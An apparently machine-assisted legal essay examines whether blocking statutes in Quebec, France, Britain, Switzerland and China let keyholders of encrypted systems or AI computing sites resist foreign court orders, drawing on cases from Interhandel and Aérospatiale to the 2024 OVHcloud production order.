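# Blocking statutes as legal grounds for keyholders to refuse foreign compulsion

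## What blocking statutes forbid, and how foreign orders reach keyholders

A blocking statute is a law that forbids the people and companies it binds from complying with certain demands of a foreign state. Britain, France, Switzerland, Canada, Russia, China and the European Union all have such laws. Many began as protests against American antitrust cases and trade sanctions, and for decades they mattered mainly in legal disputes over company records. They also matter to keyholders, the people or organisations whose credential or consent a system needs to open, run or stop. That system could be an encrypted archive or a large AI computing site. Putting keyholders under a blocking statute seems to be a way to keep a foreign government from forcing them, but it may also make their refusal the policy of the government behind the statute rather than their own decision.

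Suppose a keyholder lives in state B, the home state, and receives an order from state A, the demanding state, to hand over the key. Handing it over is an offence under B's law, but refusing puts the keyholder in contempt of A's court, which can impose fines or enter a default judgment.

A very similar case involved the business records of Asbestos Corporation Limited, a Quebec company that stopped mining around 1986. It has about eleven employees, and all its assets are in Quebec. In July 2023 a South Carolina court hearing an asbestos injury suit ordered the company to answer the plaintiff's questions and send someone to testify. The company replied that Quebec's records law forbade it to comply. According to Raymond Chabot's *Pre-filing Report of the Proposed Monitor* (2025), the court held the company in contempt that September, struck out its defence and appointed a receiver to run its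 American litigation and its insurance claims. In 2025 a Washington state court imposed US$68,000 in sanctions on the company for the same refusal, then entered a US$16.2 million judgment after a hearing at which the company could not contest the damages. A California court imposed only US$1,000 and no further penalty for the time being.

The insolvency firm Raymond Chabot filed that report in a proceeding that the company's own insurers had begun, and the report's tone is partisan. But *La curieuse histoire de la Loi sur les dossiers d'entreprises* (Laganière, 2026), a law professor's history of the Quebec statute, also traces the South Carolina sanctions directly to the company's reliance on that statute.

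### How an order crosses a border

A court in A has no bailiffs in B. Its order works through whatever the keyholder has, or wants, in A.

The court can most easily apply pressure through local companies and staff, since it can fine the companies and summon the staff. Money is the next easiest target, even if it is held outside A. The South Carolina receiver claimed the Quebec company's rights under its London insurance policies and sued many of its insurers. Protection from a company's home courts does not always stop this. In May 2026, South Carolina's top court backed the receiver of an English company even though the English High Court had issued a worldwide injunction against the receiver, according to Insurance Business' *South Carolina top court backs receiver chasing English asbestos insurer's assets*. The American court reasoned that American law determines its power over a foreign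 company.

Selling into a market can be enough to bring a company within reach of its courts. In *Welch v. Advance Auto Parts, Inc.* (2025), the South Carolina Supreme Court upheld sanctions against a second Quebec company, Atlas Turner, whose alleged link to the state was asbestos insulation sold to installers between 1967 and 1973. Foreign banks are even more exposed because they need accounts with American banks to move dollars. *Coping with Anti-Investigative Law in Global Corporate Enforcement* (Zhou, 2023) describes a law, in force since 2021, that lets American prosecutors demand records foreign banks keep abroad and narrows the banks' right to object on grounds of local secrecy.

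Travel restrictions are another form of pressure. The Libertad Act of 1996 lets American nationals sue companies that profit from property Cuba confiscated. A European company that does not appear in such a suit risks a default judgment and, as *The Legacy of the Libertad Act* (2019) points out, exclusion from the United States. For an individual keyholder with no business abroad, exclusion may hurt most, since it affects family visits and conferences as well as work.

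Courts in the United States and Canada look beyond a document's location to whether the person under the order has "possession, custody or control" of it, which roughly means the legal right, or in some courts the practical ability, to obtain it. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Quebec asbestos companies to produce in British Columbia, within 30 days, every relevant document in their possession and control, whether inside or outside Quebec. Moving a server abroad therefore does little if the company subject to A's jurisdiction can still tell someone to open it. The same applies to a key held by a foreign subsidiary that takes instructions from its parent, but not to a key held by an independent person, because the parent has no right to demand it.

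Some governments have responded with rules that favour cloud providers outside American control. *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the US secretary of state told diplomats to challenge foreign rules that could cause American technology companies to lose contracts.

Country A can do little to a keyholder who has no staff, money, customers or travel plans there, whatever B's law provides. Blocking statutes matter for keyholders who have something to lose in A, which includes most firms capable of running a large computing site.

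### Asking through the front door

A can also ask B to obtain evidence for it through a treaty process called mutual legal assistance. Gibson Dunn's *Navigating Blocking Statutes in Government Investigations* (2026) describes the steps for an American criminal request to France. The US Justice Department writes to a bureau for international criminal assistance, which passes the request to a prosecutor or investigating judge. A magistrate supervises the collection of evidence, SISSE (the French agency for economic security) reviews it, and the results return through the same diplomatic channel. In civil cases, a court in A instead sends a letter of request to a court in B, which can refuse if carrying it out would infringe B's sovereignty or security.

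Many blocking statutes exist to push foreign investigators onto this route. Investigators dislike it because it is slow and because, as Financier Worldwide's *The impact of blocking statutes on cross-border internal investigations* (2019) notes, it offers little assurance about what they will receive. It also covers only evidence, which matters for keys. A treaty of this kind lets A ask for a log file, but gives it no obvious way to ask that B make one of its residents approve a computation.

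Where no treaty settles the matter, judges turn to comity, the respect a court gives to another state's laws and interests when they conflict with its own. Laganière quotes the Canadian Supreme Court's 1981 explanation that courts give effect to foreign laws and rulings out of mutual deference rather than obligation. Comity can help either side, since B's court may owe some respect to A's request and A's court may owe some to B's prohibition. Because judges have to weigh these competing laws and interests, a keyholder cannot know in advance how much comity will help.

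### What the statutes block, and who can lift the block

The first blocking statute grew out of an American investigation of a suspected newsprint cartel. In March 1947 antitrust officials subpoenaed several dozen Canadian companies for records kept in Canada, and a New York court upheld the subpoenas because the companies did business in the United States. In late October Ontario's legislature took four days to pass a law against sending business records abroad on a foreign authority's demand. American officials withdrew the subpoenas three weeks later, but only after talks in Ottawa had settled which information they would get. Quebec copied the Ontario text almost word for word in 1958. Britain passed an emergency act in 1964, when American officials were investigating North Atlantic shipping (Trade Knowledge Exchange, *US Economic Sanctions against Iran*), and Canada made secrecy rules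 for uranium in 1976 during another cartel case. Britain later replaced its act with the much broader *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* (UK Parliament, 1980). According to *The Protection of Trading Interests Bill* (Owles, 1980), the trade secretary, John Nott, presented it as a defence against countries that unilaterally enforce their own economic policies in international trade.

Blocking statutes differ in which foreign demands they block. A disclosure demand is an order to hand over data, records or a key. An action demand is an order to do something or stop doing it, such as approving a computation or cutting off a customer. The statutes also differ in their penalties and in whether they have an approval clause, which lets the home government permit compliance. The 1947 law survives as Ontario's *Business Records Protection Act* (1990), which contrasts usefully with three European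 statutes.

| Law | What it blocks | Who can lift the block | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 1947 | Sending business records out of the province on a foreign demand | No official; another Ontario or federal law may allow the transfer | A year in prison, as contempt of court |
| France, 1968 | Giving sensitive business information to foreign authorities, or gathering evidence for foreign proceedings | No permit in the statute; evidence goes by treaty | Up to six months in prison and €18,000, or €90,000 for a company |
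| Britain, 1980 | Producing commercial documents, or obeying foreign trade measures, once a minister so directs | The minister | A fine |
| Switzerland, Article 271 of the criminal code | Acts on Swiss soil for a foreign state that only Swiss officials may perform | Federal authorities | Criminal conviction |

Most of these laws wholly or mainly restrict disclosure, as do GDPR Article 48 and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law. The first half of the British act instead lets a minister forbid compliance with any "requirement or prohibition" that a foreign trade measure imposes. Ministers used this power against American measures on Cuba through the UK Government's *1992 No. 2449* (1992).

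In Britain nothing is forbidden until a minister acts, whereas the bans in Ontario and Quebec always apply and no minister can waive them. A transfer from either province is allowed only if another law authorises it, and a court decides whether one does. Quebec's Court of Appeal held in the 1980s that the general power of Quebec judges to help foreign courts was not such a law. It has kept to that broad reading of the ban, while admitting that the statute perhaps goes too far. Ontario's judges have read nearly identical words more narrowly.

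Unlike most of the other laws, Swiss law distinguishes between voluntary and compelled disclosure. According to Gibson Dunn, since January 2026 a Swiss-based party to a foreign lawsuit may voluntarily hand over its own documents, as long as it follows other Swiss rules on secrecy and data protection. If the foreign court threatens contempt, the request must go through official assistance.

### Three things such a law might do

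People who recommend blocking statutes as a shield tend to run together three quite different effects:

- The statute may excuse the keyholder in A's courts. The judge accepts that B's law made obedience unlawful, and drops the order or the punishment. The strongest version is a defence called foreign state compulsion, which excuses conduct because another state's law required it.
- It may make compliance costlier than refusal, so that a keyholder who looks only to their own interest still says no.
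- It may move the decision to B's government, which then chooses whether A gets what it wants.

A law can have any of these effects without the others, so each needs its own evidence. The Quebec statute did not excuse Asbestos Corporation in South Carolina or Washington.

If *p* is the chance of punishment and *F* its size, the expected penalty is *p*(A) × *F*(A) for refusing and *p*(B) × *F*(B) for complying. Under many blocking statutes, the penalty for complying is much the smaller of the two. A French company that breaks the 1968 law faces a fine of at most €90,000, and in 2019 Financier Worldwide reported only one conviction, of a lawyer who was fined €10,000. The Washington judgment was about US$16.2 million. Asbestos Corporation still refused, but that is weak evidence that the Quebec law deterred it from complying, since refusing also kept its files away from people suing it. Weak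 enforcement at home also makes a statute less persuasive as an excuse abroad. American and British judges have ordered disclosure partly because they thought prosecution unlikely. Park, in a student post for the *Fordham International Law Journal*, sensibly concludes that states should consider how far they are prepared to enforce their own statutes.

Companies that comply with foreign restrictions can face private lawsuits as well as prosecution. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) reports a Shanghai ruling that awarded damages against a Singaporean carrier for refusing a Chinese manufacturer's cargo because of American export controls. The manufacturer, as the injured customer, had a strong incentive to enforce the law.

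The British act lets the government decide whether a keyholder has a legal ground to refuse. A minister chooses whether to forbid compliance, and may make the ban subject to consent. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, no prosecution can start without a minister or the attorney general. A keyholder can therefore rely on such a law only as long as the government wants them to. If the minister consents to A's demand, a keyholder who still objects must refuse in their own name, without the statute's support. Zurich, the Swiss insurer, itself sought government permission to comply in 2019, when it applied to the Swiss finance ministry for a waiver of Article 271 so that it could give American tax prosecutors full disclosure.

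Quebec's law avoids this, because no minister decides whether it applies. As a result, however, private companies invoke it in all kinds of commercial disputes, whether or not Quebec has any interest in the outcome, which makes it hard for a foreign judge to see the law as expressing a serious public policy. Laganière suggests making the law depend on government intervention, or repealing it. Requiring government intervention would probably earn the law more respect abroad, but it would also let the government decide whether the law applies.

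### When several keyholders must act together

A threshold arrangement, written *k* of *n*, is a system with *n* keyholders in which any *k* of them together can authorise an act. Suppose an AI computing site has five keyholders and starts a large training run only when three approve. The run can still go ahead if one or two refuse, but not if three do, because only two keyholders remain. So a state needs three approvals to force the run, or three refusals to prevent it.

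Suppose two of the five keyholders live in A, one in B and two in other countries. A orders its own residents to approve and needs one more approval. It turns to the keyholder in B, who has a subsidiary or a bank account within A's reach. The outcome then depends on B's blocking statute.

A can frame its order in two ways. It can demand the key and then use it, which is a disclosure demand. The British act would have a fair chance of covering this if a minister chose to invoke it, because it defines a document to include any device on which material is stored, and a smartcard holding a key to a business's system seems to fit. Or A can leave the key where it is and order the keyholder to approve the run. That is an action demand, and a disclosure law may not cover it, because the keyholder sends an approval abroad rather than a record. A lawyer in Ontario might argue that a signed approval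 is "material in any way relating to any business", which Ontario's act forbids anyone to send abroad on foreign orders. The argument has some merit, but it stretches a law about files, and a keyholder who relied on it would risk their own assets.

Even the part of the British act that covers actions is poorly suited to keyholders. It applies to measures that regulate or control international trade, and an order to approve a training run might not be one, for example if it were made under emergency powers. The act's bans bind people who carry on business in the United Kingdom, which may leave out an employee who holds a key in their own name. A foreign national also commits no offence by complying while outside the country, so A could invite a keyholder who is a foreign national to travel abroad and comply there.

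Laws against disclosure still matter in a threshold arrangement, because without them A could collect three keys and would no longer need anyone's approval. Orders to withhold approval are harder for any statute to counter. If A orders a keyholder in B not to approve a run, and B forbids the keyholder to obey, the keyholder can stay silent and give no reason. Keyholders are meant to use their own judgment, so B's prosecutor would have to prove that the keyholder stayed silent to obey A and not because of that judgment.

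## How American courts treat foreign blocking statutes

Since the 1950s, companies have argued in American courts that a foreign law forbids them to obey a court order. Almost all of these disputes are about documents. The leading case concerned the French blocking statute. How much weight judges give that statute depends a good deal on how rarely France has enforced it.

### The French law and its single conviction

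Law 68-678 of July 1968 began as a shipping measure. The text that the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, adopted that year covered documents about sea transport and let the merchant marine minister define which ones. Parliament widened the law in 1980, and the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la communication de documents et renseignements* (1980) replaced its title, which had mentioned only maritime trade.

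A 2025 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, reprints the amended text. It contains two bans:

- Article 1 forbids giving a foreign public authority economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. It binds French nationals, people who usually live in France, and the managers, agents and employees of organisations with a seat or establishment there, wherever they are when they disclose it.
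- Article 1 bis binds everyone. It forbids asking for, looking for or passing on the same kinds of information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, whether or not disclosure would harm France.

Both bans are subject to treaties. Anyone who receives a foreign request of this kind must tell the responsible minister without delay. Breaking either ban carries the prison term and fines given earlier.

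A cryptographic key is arguably technical information, so a French keyholder who gave one to a foreign ministry could break Article 1 if the system mattered to France's security. Article 1 bis would cover a key that unlocks evidence, but probably not one that a foreign government wants to run a machine with, because that government is not preparing a case. Neither article mentions approving a computation.

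French judges have interpreted the French blocking statute broadly. *No More Safe Harbour*, published by the IADC, an association of defence lawyers, describes a case in which the American company Arjowiggins wanted documents from a former French subsidiary to defend itself against a product liability suit in the United States. The Nancy Court of Appeal refused to order the subsidiary to hand them over and suggested that Arjowiggins use the Hague Evidence Convention, the 1970 treaty that governs letters of request.

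French prosecutors, on the other hand, have rarely enforced the statute. Their only known conviction is of a lawyer, usually called Christopher X, who lost his case in France's highest criminal court in December 2007. He had been working for an American law firm that represented California's insurance department in a federal lawsuit, and he informally obtained information from a French insurer, as Park recounts in the Fordham International Law Journal's *How Savvy U.S. Courts Decide to Order Cross-Border Discovery*. Because he had sought evidence from someone else, his case is little guide to what would happen to a keyholder, which would be giving up its own files because an American judge had ordered it to.

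A 2016 parliamentary mission, quoted in the Assemblée nationale report, found that American courts had always set the French blocking statute aside because they saw no real risk of prosecution. French officials told the mission that there had rarely been much will to apply the law. The mission also heard complaints that the drafting was so general that companies could cite the law in argument when they had nothing truly sensitive to protect. In 2019 the parliamentarian Raphaël Gauvain counted one court decision in fifty years and found no prosecution policy.

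The French government responded with a decree in 2022. Since 1 April of that year, according to Jones Day's *France Adopts New Decree Reinforcing the Effectiveness of French Blocking Statute* (2022), any company that receives an American-style demand for evidence must contact SISSE, the economic security office. SISSE has a month to give its opinion on whether the statute applies, and it tells the company which categories of documents may leave France. According to Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022), the company must submit a chart of who controls it, the names of its main competitors, the reasons for the foreign request and its correspondence with the requester.

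A government leaflet, SISSE's *Comment réagir à une demande étrangère d'informations ?*, tells companies to consult the office before disclosing anything, even if they want to cooperate or report their own wrongdoing. SISSE may redirect the request to a treaty channel or decide that certain documents must stay in France. Its opinion comes with an English translation that the company can send to the foreign authority. AASSDN's *Guerre économique*, a summary of the parliamentary report, says that referrals have increased fivefold and that the law now gives real protection. These claims are hard for outsiders to check because, as Gibson Dunn notes, SISSE does not publish its opinions. A fivefold rise from a very low base may also still mean few referrals.

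The procedure gives a company a recent ministry letter about the specific documents, which is better to show an American judge than the text of an old law alone. But, as under the British act, the question goes to the government. If SISSE concludes the statute does not cover the demand, the other side may well ask to see that opinion.

### Interhandel and the confiscated records

A foreign blocking statute has usually had more influence on what an American judge does to a party that fails to obey an order than on whether the judge issues the order.

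The distinction goes back to I.G. Chemie, or Interhandel, a Swiss holding company. In 1948 it sued to recover more than $100 million in cash and shares that the United States had seized during the war as the property of I.G. Farben, the German chemical firm. The American government suspected that Interhandel was a front for Farben and asked for the records of its Swiss bank, Sturzenegger & Cie. The trial court ordered Interhandel to produce them. The Swiss federal attorney thought this would violate Swiss laws on economic espionage and bank secrecy, and so "confiscated" the records, leaving them at the bank but barring it from passing them to anyone else.

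Interhandel still tried to comply by collecting waivers from the bank's customers and releases from the Swiss government, and by July 1956 it had obtained over 190,000 documents. It also proposed, with Swiss approval, that a neutral expert, possibly an American, read the files and identify the relevant ones without breaching secrecy. The trial court refused to consider this plan and dismissed the suit.

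In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to produce the records but reversed the dismissal. The records were within Interhandel's control, and the justices worried that a contrary ruling would encourage people to place American assets with firms whose governments guarantee secrecy. But Interhandel had been unable to comply, and a court-appointed investigator had found that it acted in good faith and had not colluded with the Swiss authorities. The Court considered fear of prosecution a "weighty excuse", even when the prosecutor would be foreign. Dismissing the claim on those facts would have raised serious constitutional doubts about depriving a party of property without due process.

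The ruling only allowed Interhandel to continue its case. The company still had to prove that it was not an enemy company, and the trial judge could draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records.

Parts of this decision could work against a party that relies on a blocking statute. The American government argued that Interhandel had arranged its affairs before 1941 to take advantage of Swiss secrecy, and had therefore "deliberately courted legal impediments" to disclosure. The justices did not decide whether this was true, because the lower courts had made no such finding. But they said such facts would have a "vital bearing" on whether dismissal was justified, and they left the government free to try to prove them later.

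An AI developer that places keys with people in state B because B has a blocking statute is courting an impediment in almost exactly this sense, and if its security plan gives that reason, the plan is evidence of it. The keyholder may be in a better position than the developer, because someone who has always lived in B and who took the role without designing the arrangement can say that they did not court the impediment. A judge might accept this argument from an independent individual and reject it from a subsidiary set up for the purpose, though *Rogers* does not settle either case.

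The other difficulty is that a keyholder who wants an American court to excuse them must normally show good faith by asking B for permission to comply. The investigator asked whether Interhandel had tried everything a reasonable person would have tried, and the justices remarked that the company was well placed to plead with its own government to relax the rules. A keyholder who thinks A's order is dangerous, and would refuse it under any law, therefore has to request permission that they hope B will withhold, and they lose the excuse if B grants it.

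### Aérospatiale and the balancing test

The next case to reach the Supreme Court involved two aircraft makers owned by the French state, which were sued in Iowa over the crash of a Rallye light aircraft. The plaintiffs demanded design documents and answers to questions through discovery, the American procedure that requires each side in a lawsuit to give the other relevant information before trial. The companies replied that French law allowed them to provide evidence only through the Hague Convention.

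In *Society Nat. Ind. Aero. v. U. S. Dist. Court* (1987), usually called *Aérospatiale*, all the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the Hague Evidence Convention was not the only lawful way to obtain evidence abroad. By five votes to four, the Court also refused to make litigants try the Convention first. One of the majority's reasons was that the French companies had chosen to sell aircraft in the United States, and making their opponents go through a foreign ministry would have unfairly spared them burdens that American manufacturers bear.

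The majority wrote in a footnote that blocking statutes "do not deprive an American court of the power" to order production, even if producing the evidence breaks them. It said that the French law, read literally, would forbid an American judge to order a French party to answer even the simplest question. The statute mattered only so far as its terms and enforcement showed what specific material France wanted to keep secret, and why. Under this standard, a broad ban that nobody enforces carries little weight, and a narrow one that prosecutors use should carry more, though it still would not bind the judge.

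The judge must weigh the interests case by case. Another footnote lists five factors from a draft of the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law on foreign relations. Lower courts turned these factors into a test, and several added two more, the hardship compliance would cause and the good faith of the resisting party. The right-hand column below applies all seven factors to a demand for a key held by a person in state B.

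| What the judge weighs | A key held in state B |
|---|---|
| How important the information is to the case | Favours disclosure if the key alone unlocks crucial evidence |
| How specific the request is | Favours disclosure, since a single key is as specific as a request can be |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | Favours the keyholder who generated the key in B |
| Whether there is another way to get it | Favours the keyholder while other keyholders or a treaty could supply what A needs |
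| Which country's important interests would suffer | Uncertain, and likely to dominate if A pleads national security |
| Hardship of complying | Favours the keyholder if B really prosecutes |
| Good faith of the party resisting | Depends on why the key is in B and whether the keyholder sought permission |

Some courts also consider whether an order is likely to achieve compliance, a factor that *Court-Ordered Law Breaking* (Sant, 2015) traces to a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision. This may help a keyholder who has no money or business in the United States, though such a keyholder needs the help least because American courts already have little leverage over them.

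The four dissenters in *Aérospatiale* agreed that the treaty was not exclusive, but wanted judges to use it first in most cases. Justice Blackmun, who wrote for them, argued that trial judges are poorly equipped to weigh foreign interests, a task normally left to diplomats, and would tend to use the procedures they already knew.

### Two judges, nearly the same facts

The test favoured the company in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, a 2022 ruling in New York. Victims of atrocities in Sudan had sued the French bank for processing payments for Sudanese entities, conduct for which it had pleaded guilty to sanctions violations in 2014. The bank had replaced names in French and Swiss documents with pseudonyms, and the plaintiffs asked the judge to make it restore some of them. *French Blocking Statute, a revival* (Saffroy and Bastien, 2023) describes how the judge applied the seven factors.

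On national interests, the judge noted that the French statute limits foreign evidence-gathering and that European data protection law requires a test of necessity that American discovery rules do not contain. On hardship, both sides conceded that prosecutions were extremely rare. The judge still counted the risk, "however slight", because the plaintiffs were in effect asking the bank to break the laws of countries where it operates. The judge also found that the bank had resisted in good faith, and the plaintiffs could seek the information through the Hague Convention instead. Their request to restore the names therefore failed.

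The form of the request probably helped the bank. Removing pseudonyms is a smaller matter than producing withheld files, so a refusal harmed the plaintiffs less than it would in most cases. The ruling also came from a single trial judge. *4 Years After Christopher X, US Courts Afford FBS Little Deference* (2012) describes earlier antitrust litigation over air freight, in which a judge ordered Air France to produce documents despite the same French statute. That judge distinguished the Christopher X conviction and thought France was unlikely to pursue the airline. The judge in the bank's case looked at much the same enforcement record but treated the small risk as a real hardship, so a keyholder's lawyer could not responsibly promise either result.

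### How often judges order disclosure anyway

Sant tested Blackmun's prediction by counting how courts had decided each factor. Four of the original five factors call for subjective judgment. Courts found that each of these four favoured American discovery at least four times as often as they found the opposite, and for two of them the ratio was at least ten to one. Sixty percent of all American court orders requiring someone to violate foreign law came in the five years before he wrote. Requests for such orders had risen by 2,500 percent between the first decade after *Aérospatiale* and the most recent one.

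Some of that growth is tactical. Sant describes litigants who demand documents they do not need because the other side cannot lawfully produce them and will settle to avoid the demand. In the cases he studied, courts were over 50 percent more likely to find that a factor favoured foreign law if the country was Western, but there were too few cases for this to be statistically significant.

Sant's ratios should be read with caution, because he had himself litigated a dispute of this kind and because they describe findings on single factors, not the share of cases that ended in disclosure. A judge who has already decided the outcome may also interpret several factors to support it. Zhou objects more broadly that counting outcomes hides the reasons behind them, especially a distinction many judges draw without saying so, between laws that exist to obstruct American proceedings and laws that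 protect something specific, such as bank customers. Judges have sometimes deferred to the second kind. In 1972 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a refusal to order disclosure of a Swiss bank's customers, and in 2011 a trial judge there declined to make a Chinese bank produce documents in breach of Chinese law.

Weak objections probably also explain part of the imbalance. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Foreign Data Protection Laws* reports that companies often quote a foreign statute without showing that it covers the documents or that anyone enforces it, and that courts give these references little or no weight. But the post also supports Sant's suspicion of bias. Judges define the American interest so broadly, as an interest in deciding cases fully and fairly, that this factor always favours disclosure. Even allowing for weak objections, a keyholder should expect to lose this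 argument more often than not.

Criminal investigators often get the information they want without a court ruling. US Justice Department policy requires a company that cites a foreign ban to prove that the ban exists and to propose lawful alternatives. Gibson Dunn gives two examples of the resulting deals. In its 2010 settlement, the French engineering company Technip accepted an outside monitor, who would remove any passages protected by French law before the reports went to Washington. The Justice Department would then request the full version from France through mutual legal assistance, which left French authorities to decide whether to release it. Technip promised not to object. In 2020, Airbus agreed to list everything it withheld and justify each item.

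### The Chinese banks

A bank that needs dollars is much less able to resist. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks. American prosecutors were investigating how North Korea paid for its weapons programme, and wanted the banks' records on a Hong Kong company they suspected of being a North Korean front. The banks said that Chinese law forbade them to give the records directly to American investigators, and that the prosecutors should use the two countries' mutual legal assistance agreement. The courts thought that route was unpromising given how China had handled earlier requests, and gave great weight to the American interest in national security. Each bank faced a fine of $50,000 a day until it complied.

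The same court had been far more hesitant in a different case in 1987. Sant quotes its remark that ordering someone to break a country's law, especially within that country, caused the judges "considerable discomfort".

A fine of $50,000 a day comes to about $18 million a year, which a large bank could pay for a long time if its government wanted it to. Losing its accounts at American banks would be harder to withstand, because that would cut it off from most dollar payments. A section of the 2001 Patriot Act lets the government subpoena foreign banks that have such accounts, and tell American banks to close the accounts of any that defy the subpoena. Prosecutors used this section to reach one of the three banks, which had no branch in the United States. The later law mentioned above, in force since 2021, extended these subpoenas to more records.

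Keyholders are exposed in the same way wherever they depend on something that A controls. For a computing firm, this might be a cloud contract or a supply of chips. Shielding the firm from fines, or even paying the fines for it, would leave the larger threat in place.

### Vitamin C: when foreign law did defeat the claim

Chinese companies have also eventually won by relying on Chinese law, in a case that began in 2005. American buyers accused Chinese manufacturers of vitamin C of fixing export prices. The manufacturers did not deny coordinating but argued that their government had required it, and China's commerce ministry told the court the same. The trial judge did not accept the ministry's account of Chinese law, and in 2013 the buyers won a judgment of about $147 million.

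An appeals court in New York reversed this in 2016, holding that American judges must accept a foreign government's reasonable official explanation of its own law. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2018. It held that a judge should give such a statement respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. The weight it deserves depends on factors such as its clarity and thoroughness, the authority of the body that made it, and whether it fits the government's other statements. The last factor was a problem for the manufacturers because China had told the World Trade Organization that it had given up controlling vitamin C exports.

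In 2021 the appeals court reconsidered the Chinese rules and, by a majority, reached the same result as before. It found that Chinese law had required the manufacturers to fix prices, so they could not have obeyed both countries' laws, and it dismissed the claim on grounds of comity. The reasoning is close to the defence of foreign state compulsion, although the court treated compulsion as one factor in a wider weighing of interests.

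Chinese law protected the vitamin makers but not the banks, partly because the demands differed. The buyers wanted damages for something the manufacturers had already done in China, under rules that regulated an industry and were not written to defeat an American court. The prosecutors wanted the banks to do something in the future, and the banks relied on a rule about how evidence may leave the country. *Aérospatiale* quotes the *Restatement*'s view that laws that only keep evidence from a court deserve less deference than laws that govern how people behave. The buyers were also private parties, whereas the prosecutors represented a government investigating weapons finance, and no court was likely to put that government's interest second.

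An order to approve a computation falls somewhere between the two. It is an action demand that the keyholder would carry out in B, where B's law on running computing sites would normally apply. If B had a general rule against starting a large training run without a B safety licence, a keyholder who refused would be in much the same position as the vitamin makers. If B's law only prohibited obeying foreign orders to start one, an American judge would probably treat it as a blocking statute. The keyholder would also differ from the vitamin makers, who were defending past conduct, by asking to be excused from an order they could still obey.

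The vitamin makers also won by showing that they had no choice. The more convincingly a keyholder proves compulsion, the more clearly country B is responsible for the refusal. A keyholder weakens the defence by telling the court that they judged the training run unsafe and would have refused anyway. A ministry that wants to help the keyholder will tell the court in writing that national policy requires the refusal, and country A's government will treat that letter as an admission that B is responsible.

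### Do data protection laws deserve more weight?

Companies increasingly rely on data protection laws instead of blocking statutes. The Transnational Litigation Blog's post argues that judges should take data protection laws more seriously. The French statute exists to stop foreign evidence-gathering, so the only policy behind it is disagreement with American discovery. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's privacy whether or not anyone is suing in the United States. China's data laws serve national security and economic aims as well. A judge who overrides such a law overrides a substantive policy choice that American states also make. California, for example, has given consumers some control over their data.

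The argument holds only if the home state enforces the law generally and protects the same data at home that it refuses to send abroad. There is some evidence that China does. In 2022 it fined its largest ride-hailing company $1.2 billion for data violations, although the post concedes that the government's motives may have been political.

Most American judges have so far not accepted foreign blocking statutes as a reason to refuse discovery. Yeung (2023), in *Do PRC Blocking Statutes Excuse Chinese Entities from US Discovery Obligations?*, reports that American courts had consistently refused to excuse Chinese defendants, who struggled to show a real burden because there was little sign of China punishing anyone for complying. Judges also rely on exceptions in the foreign laws themselves. The GDPR allows some transfers that are necessary for legal claims. China's personal information law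 has an exception for legal obligations, and in *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* a judge held that this covered an American court's order, so the law did not stop the defendant from sending its computers from China for inspection. Chinese regulators might not accept this reading, which would let any foreign court order override the statute.

Zhou argues that in rulings like this, a judge who finds a true conflict with a plain blocking statute must choose between two governments, and nearly always chooses the American one. If the foreign law is more specific, the judge can often find an interpretation that avoids the conflict, or work around it. In a case involving the messaging company Telegram, Park notes, a court let the defendants black out personal details in bank records. Another court made the party requesting the documents pay for the data protection review and cover the other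 side's losses if the disclosure broke European law. These outcomes are milder than contempt, and may be all the protection many companies need.

Blocking statutes and data laws with broader aims can also overlap. China's data laws contain clauses that forbid giving data to foreign courts or police without official approval, and those clauses function as a blocking statute. A judge can respect the privacy rules and still give the clause about foreign courts no more weight than the French law received in *Aérospatiale*.

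The stronger half of this argument applies rather poorly to keys. Redaction is useless because a key works only when it is complete, and it then gives full access. A key to a computing site is also not personal data in any ordinary sense, so privacy law gives its holder few arguments. A law that protected the security of critical computing systems, and that B applied to its own officials as strictly as to foreigners, would give an American judge a more serious interest to weigh.

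## OVHcloud and the Canadian production order

In 2024 Canadian police tried to get customer data from OVHcloud, a French company that is Europe's largest cloud provider. The case tested whether France's 2022 reforms would lead foreign courts to give its blocking statute more weight. SISSE told the company in writing that complying would be illegal under French law, and the French justice ministry offered to send the data by treaty. An Ontario judge still ordered the company to hand over the data directly, and by July 2026 it faced criminal charges in Canada.

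### An order for four addresses

On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order, which requires a person or company to hand over records that they possess or control. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force, wanted subscriber details and metadata, but not message content, for four internet addresses as part of a national security investigation. The servers behind the addresses were in France, Britain and Australia. The order named both the French parent, OVH Groupe SA, and its Montreal subsidiary, Hébergement OVH Inc.

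SISSE wrote two letters about the order, in May 2024 and January 2025, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*, which draws on court documents. In both, it warned that the 1968 law covered the data and that giving it directly to the RCMP would be illegal. On 21 February 2025, the French justice ministry promised Canadian officials faster treatment if they sent a formal request instead. The company had already secured the data, so it would not be lost while the governments corresponded.

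The RCMP did not take up the offer, and the two companies asked the court to revoke the order. Xavier Barriere, an OVHcloud lawyer in Paris, said in an affidavit that those responsible could face prison and fines in France if the companies complied, and that the companies could face contempt proceedings in Ontario if they refused.

### Did the subsidiary control the data?

Justice Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies on 25 September 2025. David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands for data, goes through the ruling in *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) and disagrees with nearly all of it. His clients are the kind of company that receives such orders, but the post also sets out the prosecution's arguments.

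The judge first had to decide whether the Canadian subsidiary had "possession or control" of the data. The subsidiary said it ran servers in Canada, did not manage the group's worldwide accounts and could not access the records. Prosecutors pointed out that it had answered earlier production orders about foreign addresses, including one hosted in Germany. The judge thought this history, together with the subsidiary's ability to have data preserved, was enough to justify the original finding of control.

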